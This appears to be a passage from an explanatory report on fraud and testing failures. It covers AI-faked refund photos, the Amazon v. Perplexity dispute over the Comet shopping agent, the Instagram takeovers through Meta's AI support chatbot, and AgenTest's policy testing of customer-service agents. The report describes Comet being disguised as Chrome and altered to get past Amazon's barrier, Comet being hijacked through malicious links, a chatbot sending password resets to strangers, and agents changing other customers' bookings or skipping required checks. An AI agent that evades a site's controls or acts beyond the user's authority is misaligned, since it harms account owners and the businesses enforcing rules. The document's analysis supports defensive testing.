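Requiring a return is the most direct remedy because it lets the shop inspect the item. Bogg Bag now asks for suspicious items back before it pays, and Boll & Branch is considering inspections at its warehouse. Requiring returns works much better for expensive bedding than for fruit, and only if the shop waits for the parcel before refunding the buyer. Merchants told Zhang and colleagues that platforms often refund the buyer before the item arrives, and that some buyers send back a counterfeit instead.

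A live video call is cheaper, and it stopped the Boll & Branch claim. Staff choose what the customer must show, so a fake is harder to prepare in advance. Recorded video is weaker evidence, as the crab case shows. Merchants said most buyers decline to film themselves opening a parcel. Many honest customers would decline too, or have already thrown the item away. Zhang and colleagues also warn that fraudsters can feed prepared video into a phone in place of the camera's picture. They cite an accuracy of only 60 per cent for one method of verifying video, although it dealt with faces rather than goods.

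Provenance data records where a picture came from. A photograph's file can record the camera and the time, and since September 2025 Chinese rules have required AI products to mark what they generate, both visibly and in the file. A mark is good evidence of a fake, but a missing mark proves very little because people can remove marks or use a foreign tool. Ordinary camera data is also easy to forge. A lawyer quoted by 肖 points out that platforms often compress pictures on upload, which may also destroy the original data in honest customers' photographs.

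Zhang and colleagues suggest putting a unique code or random pattern on each package and requiring customers to include it in photographs of the damage. This would stop someone from using one picture in claims against several shops. One merchant found the same photograph in claims against four shops. The method would be less effective against a customer like Bogg's, who had the real bag and added a rip to a real photograph of it.

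Both people and software sometimes mistake real images for fake ones and fake images for real ones. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people recognised AI-generated pictures with 61.34 per cent accuracy, and a 2021 algorithm that reached 91.78 per cent on faked videos. Neither figure comes from refund claims, and today's generators are better than those in the studies. The table applies the two figures to 1,000 claims, of which 50 are fake, assuming each method is equally accurate on real and fake pictures.

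| Accuracy | Fakes caught | Honest claims flagged | Honest share of flagged claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61.34% | 31 of 50 | 367 of 950 | 92% |
| 91.78% | 46 of 50 | 78 of 950 | 63% |

Even the better method would flag more honest customers than cheats, because honest customers are so much more common. A shop can reasonably use a detector to choose which claims to examine more closely, but it shouldn't refuse a refund based on the detector's result alone.

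Account history helps with that choice. Suppose that 10 claims out of 100 come from accounts with unusual refund records, and that four of those 10 are fake. Reviewing the 10 costs $80 and saves $120, even if hardly any of the other 90 are fake. In the article by 肖, the law professor Wu Shenkuo similarly recommends that Chinese platforms let software handle small, ordinary claims and have a person review claims that involve large orders, new accounts or frequent claimants. Forter also recommends looking at the customer as well as the picture, which is sensible even though the company sells that service.

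A merchant told Zhang and colleagues that a normal account's first few refund requests go through directly, which makes new accounts the weak point. Someone with 75 phones can probably open many of them. The researchers cite a scoring method that was 84.6 per cent accurate on rating sites, but also report that such methods can miss 35 per cent of the fraudsters when the fraud is organised. Sellers usually see only a customer's dealings with their own shop, and privacy rules make it hard for platforms to pool their records.

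Honest customers face delays, postage costs and suspicion as a result. The effects were worse in Hengshan, where a police officer told 央视新闻 that platforms had marked the whole county as high-risk and sellers had stopped sending durians and cherries to anyone there.

### Insurance claims and expense receipts

Insurers pay for damage to cars and homes based on photographs, and employers reimburse staff who submit pictures of receipts. The law firm Debevoise points out in *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) that image generators undermine both practices.

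Insurance claims are usually larger than refunds, so checking them is worthwhile at a lower rate of fraud. If a claim is worth $3,000 and an inspector's visit costs $150, visits save money once more than 5 per cent of claims are fake. Exaggerated claims are harder to deal with than invented ones. A customer with a real dent can make it look much worse in a photograph, and an inspector who arrives after the repair may not be able to tell. Many policies let the insurer refuse the whole claim if the customer has lied, but Debevoise says that insurers often pay the undisputed part when their proof of fraud isn't definitive.

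Davison (2026) notes in *A new fraud threat for insurers* that insurers also build some fraud into their prices. They estimate future claims largely from past ones, so a sudden increase in fakes could leave them with too little money set aside.

An employer can often check a receipt against company card records, which an employee can't alter with an image generator. A cash expense leaves no such record, so the employer depends on the picture as much as the shop does.

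## Amazon v. Perplexity: an agent that uses a shop as its customer would

A shop's software can be wrong about who is shopping as well as about what was damaged. Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, makes a browser called Comet. The browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon in a customer's own account. The customer requests the orders and pays for them. Amazon forbids this use of its shop, and the two companies have been in court over it since November 2025.

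### What Amazon's servers receive

The Comet browser runs on the customer's computer. Suppose a customer logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to buy paper towels. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as any browser would. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as which button to press. The Assistant follows the instruction, the browser sends the resulting request to Amazon, and the cycle repeats until the order is complete. The law firm Wilson Sonsini quotes an appeal court's finding that Perplexity "does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers".

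Amazon therefore receives requests from the customer's own machine. After a login, the browser normally sends a token with each request in place of the password. The token shows that the browser is logged in, but not whether a person or a program is controlling it. Browsers also send a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser. The browser's maker decides what that text contains, so a shop can't rely on it.

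According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves, for example in the user-agent string, and to stay on the public parts of the site. An agent that buys something from a customer's account breaks the second rule even if it identifies itself.

Amazon accuses Perplexity of breaking both. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, traces the dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its shop, identified as Google Chrome. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released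 a version of Comet that got past it.

Perplexity replies that the customer is the one using the site. In Search Engine Journal's summary of its position, an agent acting for a user has the user's permissions. CX Dive reports that Perplexity compared the Assistant to an employee the customer has hired. In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), the company added that login details stay on the customer's device and that Amazon mainly wants to keep showing people advertisements.

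That last accusation is probably partly true. Amazon has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* notes that Amazon was testing Buy For Me, a feature that buys goods from other companies' websites. But even if the rule suits Amazon commercially, Amazon's software was still meant to enforce it, and did not do so for long.

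### Tests that cannot ask who is acting

A tester would check that Amazon's order page accepts an order from a logged-in browser and refuses one from a browser that isn't logged in. An order from Comet follows the same path through the code as the logged-in order, with the right item, price and address, so a functional test would pass.

Unlike Graylog, Amazon can't check whether the caller is the owner, because an order placed through Comet carries only the customer's identity. Amazon can tell that an agent placed the order only if the agent identifies itself or behaves in a way that reveals it.

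Amazon could still write a negative test that asks Comet to buy something from a test account. By Amazon's description of events, this test would have passed just after the barrier went up on 19 August and failed about a day later because Comet had changed, even though Amazon's code had not. To keep the result current, Amazon would have to repeat the test for every new version of every shopping agent.

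Many sites try to admit only people by setting a puzzle that is hard for programs to solve. Even a perfect puzzle would be of little use here, because it can only show that a person was present when it was solved. Comet's user usually is present, and can solve the puzzle themselves, then leave the rest of the shopping to the Assistant.

Checks on behaviour have a better chance of catching an agent. *Who's Really at the Keyboard* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) advises retailers to use "transaction-velocity controls", which restrict how quickly purchases can follow one another. These should catch a program that places 50 orders in a minute, but they will not catch one that buys a single pack of paper towels, particularly if it has to wait for instructions from a distant server between clicks. If the shop makes its checks stricter, it will begin to stop customers who use a screen reader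 or let their browser fill in forms.

### Features that assumed a slow and distractible customer

Even when an order is genuine, Amazon has a reason to care whether a person or an agent places it. Several features of a shop depend on human speed and attention, though neither is written into the code.

Advertising is the simplest example. Suppose an advertiser pays $10 for 1,000 views, and one in 100 people who see the advertisement buys the product. The advertiser gets ten sales at $1 each. If agents that ignore advertisements account for 200 of the views, the same $10 buys eight sales at $1.25 each. The counter works as specified, because the page did load 1,000 times with the advertisement on it, but views were meant to measure people's attention. If agents identified themselves, Amazon could leave them out of the count, which is a better argument for the identification rule than the wish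 to show people more advertisements.

A purchase limit meant to spread stock among customers can fail even when every customer obeys it. Suppose a shop has 1,000 games consoles, allows two per customer, and has 10,000 customers who want one. If 500 of them have agents that order within seconds of the release, those 500 can buy the entire stock, two each. No account has exceeded the limit, so a test of the limit passes. The shop had also been relying on people being slow to order and on some of them being at work.

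Logged-in pages also depend on what the customer has looked at before. Kaba complains that Comet may not pick the best price or delivery method, and that it doesn't give customers the option to add an item to a delivery already on its way. The code that makes this offer may work perfectly even if the agent never passes it on. It is less clear whether the customer loses much. Someone who has asked for the cheapest paper towels may be glad not to see recommendations, and Kaba's letter doesn't include figures for how often Comet chose badly.

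### From the complaint to the injunction

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Its central accusations were that Perplexity had covertly entered customers' accounts and disguised automated activity as human browsing, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025).

Besides its terms of service, Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar California law. Under the federal act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or beyond what it was authorized to do, obtained information from it, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

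On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). She barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of the shop and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected there.

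Chesney relied on an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Power Ventures ran a service that combined people's accounts on different social networks. It had its users' permission, but it carried on after Facebook had blocked it and sent it a formal demand to stop. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held it liable. Although that case clearly resembles Comet's, Chesney thought the question was a close one, according to Wilson Sonsini. Her injunction never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit suspended it while Perplexity appealed.

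### Who "accesses" the shop

The appeal depended on the meaning of one verb. Stockopedia reports that at the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested one could see the customer as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. Perplexity instead compared its agent to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at the checkout. Rijo (2026) points out in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the three judges vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026 without choosing between the analogies.

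The judges looked instead at how the system works. Perplexity's servers do not contact Amazon's. The Assistant does operate the site, but the act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and they held that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". That leaves the customer as the one who accesses Amazon's computers. The judges did not think Perplexity had entered them by using the Assistant as its tool, because receiving screenshots and sending back instructions does not by itself amount to gaining entry.

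They distinguished Power Ventures on the same ground, because its own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The California law defines access more broadly, but it also focuses on whoever gains or causes access, so that claim failed for the same reason.

The judges also worried that if Perplexity was breaking in, customers who had asked it to do so might be criminals too. The federal act is a criminal law as well as a civil one, and courts resolve doubts about the meaning of criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that the judges found the evidence that poorly chosen products harmed Amazon weak and abstract, and the security concerns unconvincing.

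The judges kept the ruling narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They decided what "access" means in the two anti-hacking laws, for this agent and on the evidence so far. The result might differ for a more independent agent, or for one whose maker's servers contact the shop directly. The judges also left open claims based on contract or on other civil wrongs, and confirmed in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

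Digital-rights groups welcomed the decision. The Knight First Amendment Institute said that such laws should not penalise "tools that automate a user's access to their own information". The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, was less comfortable with the decision, because if the customer is the one who accesses the site, the customer may be the only party Amazon can still sue.

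Amazon asked for a new hearing before 11 judges. Its best argument was that a customer may ask for paper towels without mentioning a shop, and Perplexity's system may then decide to enter Amazon with the customer's stored login. In that case, Amazon argued, "the user never chose to visit the Amazon store" (quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). This is a difficulty for the ruling, because it is much harder to say that the customer accesses Amazon when a model chose the shop than when the customer typed its name. The judges themselves had found that the Assistant depends on Perplexity's instructions as well as the customer's. A trade group, the Software & Information Industry Association, supported the request, arguing that the judges had given too little weight to the evidence of Perplexity's control (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against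 Perplexity AI* (2026) summarises its brief). The court rejected the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. The August ruling depends heavily on the description of which computer communicates with which, so a serious error in that description could reopen the question of access.

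The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an agent made by Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself either and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent was breaking the terms "to which our customers have agreed". Technical enforcement can have some effect, since Amazon could evidently recognise Muse without Meta's cooperation, at least at first, and the August barrier against Comet had also worked at first.

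### Is this adversarial use?

The customer who wants paper towels isn't an adversary in any useful sense, because they want the shop to work as intended. Unlike the buyer who faked a video of dead crabs and took money from the seller, Comet's customer pays the full price and may not know that Amazon has a rule about agents.

Perplexity's position is different because, if Amazon's account is accurate, the company knew of the rule, met a barrier built to enforce it, and changed its product within a day so that the barrier no longer worked. That is adversarial behaviour towards Amazon's controls, whatever one thinks of the rule. It is also a policy bypass, since Comet obtained a forbidden result through the ordinary shop pages. The legal ruling doesn't settle this. The judges decided that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, but it could still have helped people, whether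 a few or millions, to break Amazon's terms.

A customer who really is hostile can use the same arrangement. Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers grab scarce concert tickets. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves with some continuing help from RMG, much as customers run Comet with help from Perplexity. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. The brokers wanted to get around the limits that kept tickets available to other people, and a shop that receives one order at a time may have trouble telling such a buyer from someone who wants two seats.

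A third party can also turn an agent against its customer. Kaba cites reports from 2025 that one click on a malicious link could make Comet's assistant steal data, and that Comet would visit an obvious phishing site and ask its user for bank details. An order from a hijacked agent would reach Amazon from the customer's computer, with the customer's login. A truthful user-agent string would not reveal the hijacking, but it would show that software was placing the order, so Amazon could ask the customer to confirm an unusual purchase before shipping it.

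## Instagram account recovery: an AI assistant and a missing ownership check

In April and May 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts, probably thousands of them, through an AI support tool that Instagram's owner, Meta, had built for people who could not log in. The tool was supposed to help only an account's owner reset the password, but it also helped strangers do so.

Meta explained the failure in letters to state attorneys general. The letter to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), calls the tool High Touch Support. Someone who can't log in can ask it to email them a link for choosing a new password. The system should have sent the link only if the address they gave matched the one on the account. It did not check this properly, and sent links to addresses unconnected to the account. Whoever received a link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor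 authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the owner's phone.

### Six weeks and 20,225 people

Meta had been testing an AI support assistant on Facebook since December 2025. On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced its launch on Facebook and Instagram. The assistant could already reset passwords on Facebook and would do so on Instagram "in the future". Meta had also begun offering it to people locked out of their Facebook or Instagram accounts, starting with some cases in the United States and Canada.

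The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give 17 April as the date of the breach, 29 days after the launch, and 31 May as the date Meta discovered it. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March. Instructions for exploiting it began to spread more widely on 31 May, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The hackers behind one video said they had used the method to take short usernames with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

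Meta told Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people, including 30 in that state. According to the letter to Nebraska, where Meta counted 37 people, it counted users who did not have two-factor authentication, whose password someone reset through the tool, and whose account an unauthorized person had "likely accessed". Meta calls this an upper bound because some of those users may have reset their own passwords. An owner who lost access to an old mailbox and gave a new address could leave much the same record as a thief.

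*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports larger figures from internal Meta documents. Hackers breached 20,000 of the roughly 34,000 affected accounts and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. A locked-out owner has little reason to change their username, so those 3,500 are fairly clear cases of theft. The number of stolen accounts is therefore probably between 3,500 and 20,225. Two-factor authentication may have protected most of the other 14,000 or so affected accounts, since Engadget reports that hackers could request resets for accounts that used it but not take them over.

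The hackers who released the video also said that their method failed against every account with two-factor authentication, a second login check. The one reported exception comes from Jane Manchun Wong, who is known for finding unreleased features in apps. Wong said that a hijacker had taken over a secondary account of Wong's, which had two-factor authentication, according to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*. The hijacker may have used another method.

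It is unclear when the attacks stopped. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone said on Monday 1 June that the company had fixed the problem. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and people on Telegram claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Android Authority reported that users of one Telegram channel claimed Meta had only removed a button and left the servers behind it open.

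Android Authority did not confirm the claim that Meta's first repair was to hide the button. Meta told the states that on the day it discovered the attacks, it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code and cancelled every outstanding link. People selling stolen usernames had a reason to exaggerate, and some owners may have lost access only because Meta now required them to pass a security check. If the claim was true, the first repair was poor, because hiding a button does not stop someone who can send requests directly to the server.

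### Persuasion or a missing comparison

Most early reports described hackers talking a chatbot into helping them. The first, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, describes a video in which a hacker asks the assistant to link a new email address to someone else's account. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compared this to how criminals manipulate human support staff. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, concluded that such chatbots "are not trustworthy enough for this application".

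Meta blames ordinary software for the failure. In its letter to Nebraska, the company maintains that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". Stone told Isaac and Tan that some back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause.

The two explanations overlap, because even the journalists' version requires a missing or broken check outside the model. If such a check had compared the addresses and refused a mismatch, a hacker who persuaded the model would still not have received a link. It is still disputed whether Meta also expected the model to refuse.

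The public evidence on that point slightly favours Meta. The request in the video was short and polite, with no elaborate story or hidden instructions. If the model had been responsible for judging ownership, there would probably be reports of refusals and of hackers trying different wordings until one worked. However, hackers publish their successes, so refusals may have gone unreported, and Meta has an interest in defending the assistant, having just introduced a similar agent for businesses. Outsiders can't verify that the tool "functioned as intended" without knowing what Meta intended.

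The descriptions of the attack also differ on a detail that affects the repair. Meta says a reset link went to the wrong address. According to Krebs on Security, the video shows the assistant first linking the new address to the account and then sending a one-time code there. If a stranger can add an address, it may already be on file when the system makes its comparison, and the comparison will succeed. Adding an address therefore also needs an ownership check.

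The one-time code could not replace that check, because entering it correctly shows only that someone can read the mailbox, not that they own the Instagram account. The British bank's cash machines had the same weakness, since nothing linked the PIN to the account.

### What the AI contributed if Meta is right

An ordinary web form that lacked the same ownership check would have exposed the same accounts. Going by Meta's explanation, the flaw is more like Graylog's than like a case of someone manipulating a model.

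The AI still mattered, because it was the reason Meta connected password resets to a new source of requests. It also made the flaw easy to exploit. The assistant accepted reset requests in plain English, so a hacker did not have to work out how Instagram's software formats them. According to Meta's launch announcement, the assistant typically responds in under five seconds.

Criminals deceive human support agents too, so The Next Web overstates its case when it argues that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity. But employees might have noticed the number of resets. If all 20,225 took place over the 44 days from 17 April to 31 May, the average was about 460 a day. At 15 minutes each, they would have taken 115 hours of staff time a day.

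Meta was also using AI to detect stolen accounts. Its launch announcement describes a system that had stopped a takeover by noticing a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. Many of the Instagram thefts also involved password changes and profile edits, but the hackers reportedly made their location appear close to the owner's. Meta was describing early tests, so the system may not have been monitoring these accounts.

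### An old function behind a new conversation

Many websites let anybody request a password reset for any account, and this is safe as long as the link goes only to the owner. The software doesn't have to know who is asking. A simple version of such a form, and a chat tool that reuses its email function, might work like this:

```
OLD FORM
receive the name of an ACCOUNT
look up the ADDRESS on file for ACCOUNT
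send a reset link for ACCOUNT to ADDRESS

NEW CHAT
receive an ACCOUNT and an ADDRESS from the conversation
send a reset link for ACCOUNT to ADDRESS
```

Both versions end with the same line, but the form takes the address from the company's records, while the chat takes it from the person asking. Meta has not published its code, so this example only illustrates how such a flaw can arise.

Tests written for the form would still pass after the chat's release, and they might even fully cover the function that sends the email. None would try a stranger's address, because the form has no field for one. The chat needs its own tests, and the table shows four.

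| Person asking | Address given | Policy | Flawed chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | On file | Send | Sends |
| Stranger | On file | Send, since only the owner receives it | Sends |
| Owner | New | Refuse | Sends |
| Stranger | New | Refuse | Sends |

The first test is the obvious one, and it runs every line of the chat code, but only the last two, which are negative tests, reveal the flaw. They also have to check where the email went, because a test that checks only the assistant's reply could pass if the assistant declined the request but the software behind it sent the link anyway.

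Meta wrote in March that it was "rigorously testing" its new AI systems, but it hasn't disclosed which tests it ran on Instagram recovery. Probably no working test gave the tool a stranger's address and checked the result. But such a test may have existed and used a different route through the software, or someone may have seen it fail and not acted.

Meta's statement that the system "did not properly verify" the address could mean that the software made no comparison, made it incorrectly, or ignored the result. Coverage figures could have missed the flaw in all three cases.

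Releasing the tool gradually may not have helped much. Isaac and Tan quote internal documents that describe it as an "ongoing experiment". An experiment can limit who sees a feature, but here the people at risk were the owners of whatever accounts those users named, even if the owners had never had access to the chat.

### Checking ownership outside the model

Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the links, and required owners of potentially affected accounts to prove their identity before logging in again. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery features across its platforms. Isaac and Tan report that Meta paused only the one Instagram experiment and left "all other entrypoints" available.

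In its letter, Meta places the planned repair in "the Instagram recovery entry point". If that wording is exact, the next entry point will need its own check. If four entry points, such as forms and chats, can each reach five sensitive functions, developers who put the checks in the entry points have to get 20 of them right, but only five if each function makes its own check. A new chat would then be covered even if its developers never thought about the check.

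An anonymous reader similarly proposed under Schneier's post that the function that emails reset links send them only to addresses the owner has already set up securely, and that the model have no access to the secret codes inside the links. The model could then misunderstand a request or act on false information without giving away the account. These limits matter even if Meta is right about Instagram, because customer-service agents have changed the wrong customer's data in experiments.

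Writing the rule into the model's instructions would be much weaker than enforcing it in fixed code. If attempts are independent, a model that wrongly approves three requests in every 1,000 will occasionally pass 1,000 negative tests in a row. A hacker who then makes 1,000 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Fixed code that compares two addresses returns the same result however someone phrases the request, and a few tests can check it fairly thoroughly, including edge cases such as capital letters.

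Two-factor authentication was already a check of this kind. It took place at login, outside the conversation, and it seems to have worked, apart from Wong's disputed case. But it was optional, so it protected only owners who had turned it on.

Honest users who have lost their old mailbox can't use a link sent there, so a strict rule about addresses locks them out unless they can prove ownership another way. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) mentions recognising a familiar device or location and asking for an optional selfie video. The model can explain these options and collect the evidence, while fixed code decides whether the evidence is sufficient and refuses to add a new address until it is. False evidence can still lead to a wrong decision, since hackers can disguise their location and a selfie video may become as easy to fake as a photograph.

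## Customer-service agents: business rules written in plain language

Meta could have enforced Instagram's ownership rule with a comparison in code. Many companies now write such rules in plain language instead and have a language model apply them. An airline's agent may be able to cancel bookings and charge cards, with only a few sentences specifying when it must refuse. In an early case from December 2023, a customer got a California Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a new car for one dollar.

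### Rules without branches

A customer-service agent gets its rules from two texts. The first is the system prompt, the instructions that the company puts before every conversation. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), a benchmark of profit-seeking customers, includes a system prompt for an online shop. Among other rules, the agent must send invoices only to the verified email address and must not "override policy or create discounts".

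The second text is the set of tool definitions, which describe each operation the agent can perform and the inputs that operation needs. A tool for adding bags might need a reservation number, the number of bags and a payment method.

The program around the model can be very short:

```
receive a MESSAGE from the customer
repeat
    send the rules, the tool definitions and the conversation to the MODEL
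    if the MODEL asks for a tool
        run the tool and add its result to the conversation
    otherwise
        send the MODEL's reply to the customer and stop
```

If a customer asks when a flight leaves, the model looks up the booking and then replies, which runs every line and both branches. Rules in the prompt add no branches, so the company could write 50 more and the coverage report would still show 100 per cent.

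The tools are ordinary code with branches, but their programmers may have written checks only for what the operation needs to work, such as whether the reservation exists.

### Alice, Bob and a valid record

In an example from *AGENTEST* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Alice asks an airline's agent to add a checked bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds the bag without checking whose reservation it is, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. The table compares this with the same request from Bob.

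| | Bob asks | Alice asks |
|---|---|---|
| Bags on Bob's reservation | One more | One more |
| Card charged | Bob's | Bob's |
| Policy | Allow | Refuse |

The database ends up the same in both cases and the difference is in the conversation, so a test that checks only the final record can't distinguish them.

The agent broke an unwritten rule that the reservation must belong to the customer. The system prompt tells the agent to identify the customer, and the tool accepts any reservation number, but neither requires the two to match. Graylog lacked the same comparison between caller and owner, but there a programmer could at least read the function that creates tokens and notice the omission.

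The airline in the example comes from τ²-bench, a widely used benchmark with simulated airline, retail and telecom agents. In each of its 278 hand-written tasks, a language model plays the customer, and the benchmark judges the agent mainly by the final state of the database, and also by whether it took a few required actions. This works well for checking whether the agent did its job, but less well for checking whether it followed the rules. An agent that changes a booking before the customer has agreed can leave the same record as one that waits.

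Stronger models also produce correct records without following the required steps. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) measured how often agents handling legitimate airline requests made a change without first doing a lookup that the task required, such as reading a reservation before cancelling it. GPT 5.4 skipped a required lookup in 33.8 per cent of its changes, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 18.5 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 14.7 per cent. An agent that skips the lookup relies on the customer's word or on a guess, and will often be right if the customer is honest.

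### How AgenTest turns text into tests

AgenTest, the system that Quan and colleagues built, first works out the rules from three sources. The first is the tool definitions, which supply formats, limits and some rules about order. If one tool needs a value that only another tool can provide, the other must run first. The second is the system prompt. A language model extracts rules from it, then rereads every passage that no rule cites, in case it missed one. The third is the model's general knowledge of the business. For each tool, the model considers questions such as whether the thing to be changed must belong to the person asking. Alice's request breaks an unwritten rule of this kind.

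Some of these inferred rules make no sense for the agent. For example, the model proposed that all passengers must be eligible to travel on their flight, but the airline's records contain nothing about eligibility, so no test could show a violation. AgenTest removes such rules and any duplicates, which cut the candidates across the three domains from 483 to 369.

It then rewrites each rule in a form that software testers call Given–When–Then. "Given" sets out the circumstances, "When" the request, and "Then" what the agent must, may or must not do. The rule in Alice's case would read roughly like this:

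```
GIVEN a reservation that belongs to another customer
WHEN  the customer asks to add a bag to it
THEN  the agent must not change the reservation
```

One rule often needs several scenarios. The airline allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, if the airline cancelled the flight, if the ticket is for business class, or if the customer's insurance covers the reason. AgenTest writes one scenario for each of the four permissions and two for the prohibition. In both prohibited scenarios the first three conditions are false, but in one the customer has no insurance, and in the other the insurance doesn't cover the reason. A tester could easily get a prohibited scenario wrong by making only one condition false. An economy ticket booked this morning is still cancellable, so a test with that ticket wouldn't check the prohibition. Expanding the rules this way turned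 369 into 551. In effect, AgenTest recreates the branches a programmer would have written if the policy were code, so a tester can count them.

For each rule, AgenTest searches the database for a suitable booking or order, and alters one if none fits. A language model then plays the customer, given a goal and only the facts that such a customer would know. A model playing Alice, for example, doesn't receive Bob's private details.

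The first test of each rule uses a cooperative customer who explains the request, answers questions and confirms when asked. Two more tests use a strategy, from a library of 67, that changes how and when the customer reveals information. For example, the customer may narrowly fail to meet a condition, or agree to a change before the agent has listed the details. AgenTest tracks which strategies have exposed violations and uses those more often.

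The oracle examines messages and tool calls as well as the final state. Ordinary code checks questions with definite answers, such as whose reservation the agent changed and in what order it called the tools. A language model judges the rest, including whether the customer agreed to something. It must quote the conversation as evidence, and AgenTest confirms that the quotation appears in the conversation.

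### 89 and 121 broken rules

Quan and colleagues ran the three τ²-bench agents on two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. They could build tests for 504 of the 551 rules, and ran three tests per rule on each model. They compared AgenTest with τ²-bench's own tasks and with two other automatic test generators, IntellAgent and MANTRA. The table counts each broken rule once, even if agents broke it in several runs.

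| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen-3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench tasks | 5 | 8 |
| MANTRA | 6 | 12 |
| IntellAgent | 20 | 41 |
| All three combined | 26 | 49 |
| AgenTest | 89 | 121 |

AgenTest found 3.4 times as many broken rules as the other methods combined on the first model and 2.5 times as many on the second. It ran more tests than τ²-bench, which has only 278 tasks, but if limited to 278 runs it would still have found an average of about 20 broken rules on the first model and about 28 on the second, compared with five and eight for τ²-bench. IntellAgent found fewer broken rules than AgenTest partly because it can't test the telecom agent.

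The other methods found 20 and 25 broken rules that AgenTest missed. Most of these came up in long conversations with several goals, such as when a customer books a flight and also asks for compensation. AgenTest tests one rule at a time, so it doesn't create those situations.

In about 60 per cent of the runs with a violation, the violation could not be detected from the final state. In roughly 40 per cent of those runs the database hadn't changed at all, and the others left a record that an agent that followed the rules could also have produced, like Bob's extra bag.

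The customer's behaviour made an even larger difference. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the cooperative customer exposed only six broken rules, against 89 for the full procedure. The full procedure had three times as many runs, but that explains little of the gap. At the cooperative customer's failure rate of 1.2 per cent, three rounds would have produced about 18 failing runs, and the full procedure produced more than 100. Choosing strategies at random exposed 84 broken rules, so whether the customer behaves awkwardly matters much more than which awkward behaviour comes next. A company that tests its agent with helpful colleagues is therefore sampling from the wrong usage profile.

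Most of the violations were less dramatic than Alice's. The largest group was invalid or invented values in a tool call, with 43 on one model and 46 on the other. Agents also broke nine rules on the first model and ten on the second by acting on another customer's property, and only AgenTest found any of these violations.

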